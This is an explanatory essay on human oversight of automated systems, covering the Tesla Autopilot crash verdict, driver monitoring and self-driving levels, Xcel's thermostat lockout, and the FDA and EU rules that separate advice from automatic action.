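George McGee bought a Tesla Model S early in 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April he was driving with Autopilot on, a few miles from home, on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit. The car reached 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer.

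The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

The table combines the times and distances in the District Court's order. The conversions between them assume a steady 62 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
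|---|---|---|
| 66 s | 1,830 m | A message on the dashboard warns that cruise control will not brake |
| 11 s | 305 m | The junction is in clear view to anybody watching |
| 5.8 s | 160 m | The Tahoe comes within the stated range of the collision warning |
| 1.65 s | 46 m | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert and gives no reason |

The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no alarm, and its emergency brakes did not engage, although both functions could operate at up to 90 mph. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

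McGee had ample room to stop when the junction came into view. Even if he took 1.5 seconds to react, he would have needed less than 100 of the 305 metres to stop by braking hard. By the time Autopilot shut off, he could no longer stop before the junction, because braking alone takes about 55 metres from that speed and only 46 were left. Instant full braking would have cut the speed at impact to about 25 mph, but McGee could not have braked that quickly with his head near the floor.

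The driver testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for responding to a stop sign. But he also wrongly believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver who believes both can look down for a phone without feeling reckless, because he thinks he risks nothing worse than a missed turn.

### How the jury divided the fault

Benavides' estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not intended for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and its emergency braking ignored objects outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

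In most earlier cases, Tesla had faced drivers or their families. The first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Benavides and Angulo, however, had never agreed to supervise the system or accepted whatever McGee had accepted on his touchscreen.

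In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as Marquette Law School (2025) reported. News reports give two totals for the verdict, and both are correct. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives $329 million, which counts all the compensation, including the share for McGee's fault. Tesla's part is smaller:

- Total compensation: $329 million − $200 million in punitive damages = $129 million
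- Tesla's share of the compensation: 33% × $129 million ≈ $43 million
- Tesla's total: $43 million + $200 million = $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. They had also offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), but the company refused.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, that no car in 2019 would have prevented it, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It warned that punishing companies for safety features that a few reckless people misuse would discourage those features and lead to more deaths.

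If Tesla's tests were fair, the point about other cars is a good answer to the complaint about braking, because Florida juries must judge a design by what was possible when the company made the car. It does not answer the other two complaints. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads. The company could have made the software enforce that without any advance in braking, as it already enforced a lower speed on other roads.

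Causation was the plaintiffs' weak point. If the car had blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road, or had suspended McGee's use of it for inattention, he would have been driving by hand. Their case therefore depended on what he would have done then. Their experts conceded that he might have reached for the phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But when a driver steering by hand looks away on a road with curves, the car soon begins to leave its lane, which reminds him to look up. Vasta and Biondi's finding that drivers on average look away more at Level 2 also supports the plaintiffs, though it cannot establish what McGee would have done. Assigning Tesla a one-third share of the blame seems defensible on this evidence.

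The punitive damages are easier to question. According to Tesla, Florida law reserves them for a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and a state appeal court had refused them earlier in 2025 on nearly identical evidence. Tesla also argued that Florida caps them at three times its share of the compensation, or about $128 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole award in February 2026. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

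Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region. Kang (2026) reported in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce backed the company. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's reputation had misled McGee, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, as Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The appeal's outcome may matter less to other victims than the verdict already has. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* relays a report that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the trial.

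### A second machine to supervise the supervisor

If people are poor at supervising a system that usually works, the manufacturer can add a driver monitor. It senses whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or uses a camera to track the head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, it responds with a message, then a sound, and eventually shuts off the automation. Driver monitoring is itself a small example of decision automation, because software decides when a person's supervision is inadequate and what should happen next.

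McGee's car had a monitor, and in three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out after he ignored its warnings. He had found that he could restore Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On his last trip he had had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have brought another strikeout. Tesla had the records but neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

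So the monitor had detected the pattern, but the penalty was too weak to change it. The monitor may also have been measuring the wrong thing in the final seconds. According to Tesla, McGee searched for the phone with one hand and held the wheel with the other. A sensor in the steering wheel can register the hand on the wheel as supervision, whereas a camera could have detected that his face was pointing at the floor. But even a camera cannot determine whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it, just as the log of opened screens in the capsule experiment could not show whether participants were paying attention to them.

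A designer also has to choose how long a driver may look away. At 62 mph, a car covers 83 metres in three seconds, so an alarm that sounds after three seconds would have left McGee time to stop if he had looked down when the junction first came into view. A one-second limit would be safer in theory, but the alarm would sound whenever a driver checked a mirror or a map for just over a second, and people disable or ignore alarms like that, as they do with speed-assistance beeps. The company that sells the car sets this limit and has a commercial reason to be lenient.

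Regulators had complained about the balance for years. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. It sent the advice to six companies, and Tesla did not respond. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later found that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with strong control over the car, and that the name could lead people to trust it too much. Tesla recalled the cars to update the software. NHTSA then opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had been adequate, and noted 20 further crashes. The crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven, but the further crashes show that the update had not ended the problem.

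The criticism of the name "Autopilot" is stronger than the evidence that it confuses drivers. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted that she had no data to show that it confused people. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though 7% of a large fleet is still a lot of drivers.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the opposite view of monitoring. Shortly before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make the car less safe, and he compared drivers to the operators who used to run lifts. As the break-even calculation for advice and automatic action showed, this reasoning is sound when a machine makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor would add by intervening. It did not apply to a car that drove through a stop sign its sensors had detected.

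Monitoring has since become more common. The European regulation that made speed assistance compulsory also requires a system that warns distracted drivers, and this requirement has applied to all new cars since July 2026. In 2024 the IIHS evaluated 14 partial automation systems and rated the safeguards on 11 of them poor.

### Taking over at Level 3

At Level 3, the user no longer has to watch the road. They may read or watch a film, but have to stay awake and return to driving when the car signals a takeover. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres during a ten-second takeover.

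The car drives those 333 metres itself, which is the main difference from Level 2. But to give ten seconds' notice, it must detect a situation it cannot handle from a third of a kilometre away. It can do this for the end of a motorway or for roadworks on its map. If a mattress falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car will reach it in three seconds, which is too little time for the user to take over. The car could stop within about 80 metres if it brakes hard at once. A Level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden emergencies alone, and the user is a fallback only for problems that develop slowly.

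Most people start to respond well within ten seconds. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues put the average takeover time at about 2.7 seconds. But the figure depends on what the person was doing beforehand, as Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, found when they combined experiments on Level 3:

| Activity before the request | Increase in takeover time |
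|---|---|
| Any active task, compared with watching the road | 0.66 |
| Something the user must put down, compared with something hands-free | 0.63 |
| A visual task, compared with a non-visual one | 0.33 |

These numbers are on the same standardised scale as Vasta and Biondi's. If takeover times typically vary by 1.5 seconds, having to put something down adds about 0.9 seconds, or 31 metres at 120 km/h. That delay is modest when the car gives ten seconds' notice.

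A good takeover also depends on more than speed, since a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside. Shi and Bengler could not examine the quality of takeovers because many of the experiments reported only reaction times. They also point out that tests in which people only watch the road underestimate takeover times and are unrealistic, because people buy such cars to be able to do something else. They suggest showing films and messages on the car's own screen, so that the user's hands are free, or providing a place to put a book down quickly.

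If the user of a Level 3 car does not respond to a request to take over, United Nations rules normally require the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request and then begin a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. A Level 3 car therefore needs some of the abilities of a Level 4 car.

Few people have bought a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, at first only for motorway traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, and later offered it in California and Nevada. In January 2026 the company launched a revised S-Class without it and concentrated on more capable Level 2 systems. This makes commercial sense because a Level 2 system costs less, works on many more roads and leaves the driver, rather than the manufacturer, responsible for the driving. But it raises a safety concern, because drivers have even less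 reason to watch the road when a Level 2 system is better.

### Driverless taxis and the people who advise them

A Level 4 car needs no supervisor inside it. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu was running them in several Chinese cities.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have led to about 78 and 26. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the gap is too wide to be chance, and claims are harder to overlook than crashes that a company reports itself. The distance is too short to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for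 each road death.

When a Waymo car cannot reliably determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it sends a query and a view from its cameras to staff in a control centre, who answer or suggest a path. Waymo says that the car does not depend on this advice and stays in control of its driving. This reverses the usual roles in decision support, since the person recommends and the machine decides. The arrangement suits the delay in a radio link, because advice about a closed road can arrive a few seconds late without harm, unlike remote steering commands.

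A Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, so it must be able to stop safely by itself, and it can choose the wrong way to stop. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from General Motors' Cruise subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, as its rules required, and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would very probably have stayed where he was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

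### Who answers under the British Act

The Florida jury divided the blame six years after the crash, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before a car goes on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without anyone monitoring it. A company must put itself forward as the authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the car behaves. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

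| Arrangement | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| Level 2 car | The driver |
| Authorised car with a person ready to take over | The authorised company, until the handover period ends |
| Authorised car with nobody ready to take over | The authorised company, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey |

The Act calls the person in the second row the user-in-charge. She cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, so if it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer without first proving a defect in the software, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

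A car like McGee's would fall in the first row, and the Act would leave its driver as legally exposed as before. The Act does make it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could persuade people that it drives itself. This addresses the confusion that NHTSA complained about, but it would not have stopped a driver who knew he was supposed to watch the road from looking down.

Responsibility moves from the company to the user when the handover period ends. If the car gives her ten seconds to take over at 120 km/h, the company is responsible for the first 333 metres. After that she is responsible as the driver, even if she is not ready to drive. To allow for this, the Act requires that the handover period be long enough for her to take control safely, and that the car cope safely if she never does.

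## Home thermostats controlled by the owner, the maker and the power company

Hardly anybody objects to a thermostat deciding when to run the heating or air conditioning. The choice of target temperature is more contentious. It may be set by the owner, by software from the thermostat's maker, or by a power company that wants the house to use less electricity on a hot afternoon. An owner who gives up this decision may be giving it to another organisation with its own goals, as well as to a machine.

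| Thermostat | Who chooses the target for 6 p.m. | What the owner can do at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable | The owner, when she enters a schedule | Change it |
| Suggests a schedule | The owner, when she accepts the software's proposal | Change it |
| Learns and sets a schedule | The maker's software, based on her past adjustments | Change it |
| Enrolled with a power company | The company, for a few hours on some days | Usually change it, occasionally nothing |

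All four thermostats run the air conditioner in much the same way. Only the second gives decision support about the schedule, and only the last two take the choice of target temperature away from the owner.

### How a thermostat learns a schedule

A learning thermostat treats each manual adjustment as evidence of the temperature the owner likes at that time of day. Methods differ between products, but a simple one could work like this. The thermostat is scheduled for 70°F (21°C) at 10 p.m., and the owner turns it down to 66°F three nights in a row. After each night, the software moves the scheduled temperature 30% of the way towards her choice, to 68.8°F, then 68.0°F, then 67.4°F. Larger steps would adapt the schedule faster, but one unusual night would then change it almost as much as a real habit.

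The method cannot detect why somebody changed the temperature. A guest's adjustment counts as much as the owner's, and a week of extra heating during an illness can become part of the schedule. The software also has to interpret a lack of adjustments, which could mean that everyone is comfortable, asleep or tired of correcting the thermostat.

### What the maker can change after the sale

The company that owns the software can change it or stop supporting it. In October 2025 Google stopped supporting its oldest Nest Learning Thermostats, models from 2011, 2012 and, in Europe, 2014. According to its *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, Google was removing them from its apps and ending features that relied on its servers, such as adjusting the temperature when everybody had left home. The British consumer group Which? reported that security updates would also end,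 and that Google blamed the difficulty of updating such early hardware.

After support ended, owners could still set the temperature on the device itself, according to CE Pro's *Google to End Support for Early Nest Learning Thermostats* (2025). This is a decent fallback, and eleven to fourteen years is a long time to support a consumer device. But owners who bought the thermostat to control it from their phones lost that function on a date Google chose. Disconnected thermostats presumably also dropped out of power companies' programmes, giving some owners back sole control of the temperature.

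Home assistants built on language models could leave more decisions to the maker's software, because people can state a complaint instead of choosing a setting. If someone says she is cold, an assistant might raise the target temperature by two degrees, turn on a heater in one room or ask which she would prefer. The owner would need to know which adjustments the assistant may make without asking, and a software update could change that.

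### How a power company changes the temperature

Demand for electricity peaks on hot afternoons, when millions of air conditioners run at once. A power company can build or buy extra generating capacity for those few hours, or it can pay customers to use less, which the industry calls demand response. With thermostats, this usually works in five steps:

1. **Enrolment.** The owner accepts the terms online and receives a credit. Google's agreement for customers of El Paso Electric shows how many parties this can involve, because a single acceptance covers the terms of Google, the power company and Uplight, a contractor.
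2. **Signal.** The power company declares an "event". The signal may come from the thermostat's manufacturer, acting on the power company's behalf, as in the terms that EnergyHub, another contractor, uses for Colorado Springs Utilities.
3. **Pre-cooling.** The thermostat may cool the house more than usual beforehand, so that it takes longer to warm up.
4. **Change of temperature.** The thermostat raises its target by a fixed amount, or switches the air conditioner off and on at intervals, for example every 15 minutes.
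5. **Opting out.** The owner can normally cancel the change by adjusting the thermostat.

Xcel Energy runs AC Rewards, a programme in which it adjusts customers' thermostats, in Colorado and several other states. An evaluation by the consulting firm Guidehouse, attached to Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), describes the Colorado version in the summer of 2020. Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours and raised the target temperature by 4°F (2.2°C) during each. The thermostats pre-cooled homes for two hours before each event. To do this, Xcel lowered the target by 2°F on Honeywell and Emerson thermostats, but ecobee thermostats used their maker's own method, so the temperature in a customer's home depended partly on the brand of thermostat.

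Such programmes save very little energy. Xcel Energy's 2022 figures for South Dakota work out at about 1 kilowatt less demand at the peak for each AC Rewards participant, but less than 2 kilowatt-hours saved over the year, worth perhaps 30 cents. The customer's $25 a year is payment for being available on a few afternoons. In the same figures, thermostat optimisation, in which software trims the everyday schedule, saves about 218 kilowatt-hours per participant but has almost no effect on the peak. These are probably planning estimates and not measurements, because the numbers of participants are round (400 and 500). Still, they show that two programmes can use the same thermostat for different goals.

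### What households noticed

Guidehouse surveyed Colorado participants just after three of the events. Only 44% knew that an event had taken place. Of those, 44% said they had opted out, or about 20% of everyone surveyed if the people who were unaware did nothing. The survey relied on self-reports, which are weaker evidence than thermostat records, but it suggests that opting out was rare mainly because most people did not notice the events.

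The evaluation also included a placebo survey, sent on a day without an event. According to Guidehouse's summary, nearly half of respondents still reported a change in comfort, so complaints after real events cannot all be due to the 4°F change. The size of the real effect is unclear because the evaluation contradicts itself, reporting that most people noticed some change during events and then giving the share as about 5%.

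Many people who had just enrolled in Xcel's programme did not know what they had agreed to. Only 10% expected events at the times given on Xcel's website, and over half expected a change of 2 or 3°F. Many expected an email beforehand, but Xcel had stopped sending these emails, although its website still listed them as an option. Some participants had software from their thermostat's maker that adjusted the temperature to save energy, and could not tell its changes from Xcel's. Guidehouse reported that participants wanted to know "who is controlling their thermostat and when". Still, about 90% said they were likely to stay in the programme, and only about 4% left each year.

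In April 2022, Xcel promised to communicate better about enrolment and events, as Guidehouse had recommended. Four months later, it controlled thermostats in a way that many of its customers did not know it could.

### The locked thermostats of August 2022

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver were above 90°F (32°C) and a power plant in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. Xcel declared an energy emergency and raised the temperature settings on its customers' thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the company confirmed locking out 22,000 customers for hours. Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the programme's entire membership, so the figure probably covers everyone enrolled in Colorado, including people who never touched their thermostats that afternoon.

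Xcel had already adjusted thermostats 35 times in the programme's six years, according to CPR News (2022), but this was the first time it had blocked households from overriding the change. It gave no warning. Tony Talarico found the thermostat at his partner's house in Arvada locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. A working air conditioner with a target of 79°F should keep running at 88°F, so in those houses the target must have been higher, Xcel must have been switching the air conditioner off at intervals, or the air conditioner must have been unable to cope with the heat.

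Denver7 reported in a follow-up that Lisa Bledsoe, a customer in Greeley, paid $99 for a service call because she thought her air conditioner had broken. The call cost almost as much as the $100 credit that customers received for enrolling.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, answered that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the payments. He said the result was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. Talarico said he had no idea the company could lock the thermostat.

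Both accounts are believable. Xcel told customers on its website that they could opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies, according to Boston 25 News. Xcel's 2019 terms for Minnesota, which may have differed from Colorado's, let customers opt out of "voluntary events" but not "mandatory events", which Xcel may call only when the grid's reliability coordinator declares that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Under the same terms, Xcel will notify customers of mandatory events by email. A customer who read carefully would have found the exception, but one who had easily opted out of earlier events had little reason to look for it.

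Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports over 6,300 new participants in nine months but does not mention the lock. By August 2026, the enrolment page, which EnergyHub hosts, promised customers "complete control" and the right to "opt out of any event, any time", without mentioning emergencies. Unless Xcel has given up its power to lock thermostats, the page is misleading about the issue that caused the complaints.

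### Why block the override at all

Three years before the lock, South Dakota's utility regulator asked Xcel Energy whether every customer could opt out at the same time (Xcel Energy, *Data Request No. 2-5*, 2019). Xcel replied that they could during ordinary events, but not during mandatory ones called for by the regional grid operator. If the programme counts as an emergency reserve, it has to work on the afternoons when customers most want to opt out.

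At 1 kilowatt each, 22,000 households reduce demand by 22 megawatts. If 44% opted out, as aware customers did in 2020, the reduction would be about 12 megawatts. Both figures are small compared with the hundreds of megawatts a power station can produce, so the lock alone is very unlikely to have saved Colorado's grid. But grid operators have to match supply and demand exactly, and when they run out of other measures they cut off whole neighbourhoods, including people who never enrolled. A few hours at 79°F is much better than a blackout that stops the air conditioning.

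As with speed limiters, part of the risk from an override therefore falls on other people. But one speeding driver can kill somebody, whereas thermostat overrides become a problem only when thousands of households use them at once. The power company could therefore allow exceptions for the few people who need them most.

The shared benefit also depends on why the grid is short of power. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) discussed the event alongside an earlier one in Texas, where it blamed regulators for giving in to energy industry lobbying instead of making the grid more resilient. Customers may reasonably accept discomfort during a rare emergency but object if the power company uses thermostat control as a cheap substitute for maintenance. One event does not show which happened in Colorado.

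### How much control people want

There are other options besides a lock and a full override. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. Participants earned a bonus for accurately predicting how 20 real students had scored on a maths test. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

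In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

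People wanted some control but hardly cared how much they had. Those allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.33 on average. The groups that could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of their members used the model.

The people in the experiment were forecasting strangers' test scores and gave up no comfort, so their situation was very different from sitting in a hot house. People also do not always distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Dietvorst and his colleagues had found earlier that most people were willing to rely on an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, and the owner of a learning thermostat will feel its mistakes within days.

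If the result carries over, a power company could let customers undo 1 or 2°F of the thermostat change during an emergency and keep most of the reduction in demand. Xcel could test this by offering the adjustment to a random half of its customers. But a company could also offer a token adjustment to make people accept a system they would otherwise refuse, and their feeling of control is a poor test of whether they can keep the house at a safe temperature.

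### Consent at enrolment and consent each time

Customers decide once, when they enrol, and the power company can then plan around that decision. But their consent may be weak. Guidehouse found that some power companies enrol customers who buy a thermostat online unless they untick a box, and it listed this among effective website features. One person's consent also covers everyone in the house. Xcel's Minnesota terms could change at any time, and customers who received a free thermostat did not own it for the first two years.

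The freedom to opt out of ordinary events is also limited. When South Dakota's regulator asked why customers who could opt out should get a rebate, Xcel Energy answered in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option. The Minnesota terms allowed it to remove such customers from the programme.

Asking for consent each time avoids most of these problems, but the company can rely less on the result. On 7 August 2025, another hot day, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. Talarico had found the thermostat locked at nearly the same temperature, but this time the setting was voluntary. An appeal can reach every customer, including the great majority who never enrolled, but it depends on people seeing the message and accepting discomfort to help others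 who may not do the same.

For ordinary events, enrolment followed by a warning and an easy way out seems a fair compromise, because a few opt-outs do little harm. A lock needs more than this, so Xcel could ask separately for permission to use it, in one plain sentence, and pay extra to customers who agree. It should also set an indoor temperature at which the lock releases, since several hours at 88°F can be dangerous for a baby or an old or ill person. A year before the lock, Guidehouse had suggested considering a temperature threshold. The Minnesota terms set no maximum and made no exception for illness.

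## How the law separates advice from automatic action

Xcel's customers had given the company the right to lock their thermostats, though some did not know they had. A contract like that leaves buyers to protect themselves, so legislators have set rules. American medical law exempts some software from regulation if it only advises and a professional can check the advice. European safety law requires makers of riskier products to design them so that people can oversee them. Liability law mostly lets manufacturers choose the design but makes them pay if a defect injures someone.

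### Advice that a professional can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made an exception for some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors, nurses and other health professionals about their patients. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four of the Act's criteria:

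1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

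A medical product with its own sensors will usually fail the first criterion, even if it only gives advice. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern, so software that analyses its readings and warns a doctor of low glucose is a device. Advice to patients fails the third criterion. The FDA counts an insulin dose calculator as a device because a patient uses it and the decision is urgent. A pump controller that doses by itself is also a device, so the exemption separates one kind of advice from another rather than advice from automatic action.

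Under the fourth criterion, that separation depends on what the professional can contribute. The FDA recommends that developers list the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out any missing or unusual patient data. In one of its examples, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt because the doctor gets the full studies and can see which best match her patient, but software that ranks treatments for depression without supplying the full studies is a device.

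### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and it issued a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency reads the statute.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the old guidance required exempt software to offer a list of treatments. The FDA still reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific directive. But it now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is partly sensible, because adding two bad options to a good one does not give a doctor a real choice. However, the FDA has relaxed its rule where the evidence for caution is strongest, since the experiments on wrong advice found the most harm when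 an aid recommended a single action.

The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it had said that software supporting them failed the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional in a hurry cannot independently review a recommendation. The National Law Review noticed that a reference to urgency remained under the third criterion, and the correction of 29 January deleted such references. The new reasoning is closer to the words of the statute, but software for urgent decisions is still classified as a device.

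| Software | The FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure with the guidelines behind them | Exempt | A professional can check the list |
| Predicts the risk of future heart trouble from a patient's records | Will not enforce device rules | Only one output is appropriate |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
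| Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | Device | A professional cannot check the ranking |

### A correct alarm that nobody has time to check

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours. Hospital software that finds signs of sepsis in a patient's records and alerts a nurse is a device under the FDA's guidance, even if the alert is correct. That classification does not ban the software, but it allows the agency to demand evidence before hospitals use it.

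If users have no time to review a system's advice, somebody else should review the software first, because nobody can judge its accuracy from one alert. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The software flags 16 of them and 80 patients who do not have it, so only one alert in six is right. Checking all 96 alerts properly, at ten minutes each, would take 16 hours. If the staff treat every flagged patient without checking, 80 people get drugs they don't need. A nurse at one bedside sees none of these figures, but a regulator can ask for them in advance.

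The rule may discourage some useful alarms, since a developer could avoid regulation by turning an alarm into a list that doctors read at leisure. What counts as urgent is also unclear. The FDA treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as urgent, although the admission may be days away. The National Law Review warned that the description could fit many healthcare settings.

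A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion for exemption requires only that a doctor be able to check a recommendation, not that she actually does so. Most of the students in the capsule study who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it. The FDA discusses automation bias and says some developers may need to test how people use their software, but requiring them to show that typical users catch planted errors would be a stronger safeguard.

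### Which products count as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies systems mainly by risk, so it covers recommendations as well as automatic actions. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product.
- Those laws require an outside body to assess the product before its maker sells it.

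A gas boiler can meet both conditions. If its software had learned to recognise blockages from the records of thousands of flues, the software would be high-risk whether it shut the boiler down or only sounded a warning. If engineers had set a threshold by hand, the Act probably would not apply, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Under the new definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so automating a task is not enough to make a product high-risk.

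A learning thermostat will probably fall outside this definition. But the Colorado thermostats did exactly what the power company wanted when they locked, so a test based on safety functions and failures would not cover the harm a working product can cause when it serves someone else's goal.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

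- **2 December 2027** is the date for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** is the date for AI in products under Article 6(1), such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear. A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Some boilers could therefore reach homes well after August 2028 without any of the oversight features the Act requires.

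Article 14, on human oversight, reaches the products in this table very unevenly.

| Product with AI | Main EU law | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler that detects a blocked flue | Gas appliances | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Insulin controller, if its algorithm counts as AI | Medical devices | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Car or airliner | Vehicle or aviation rules | No, but future rules must take the Act's requirements into account |
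| Robotic mower that recognises people | Machinery Regulation | No, but similar requirements are due by August 2028 |
| Thermostat that learns a schedule | Radio equipment | Probably not, if it serves only comfort |

### What Article 14 requires

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

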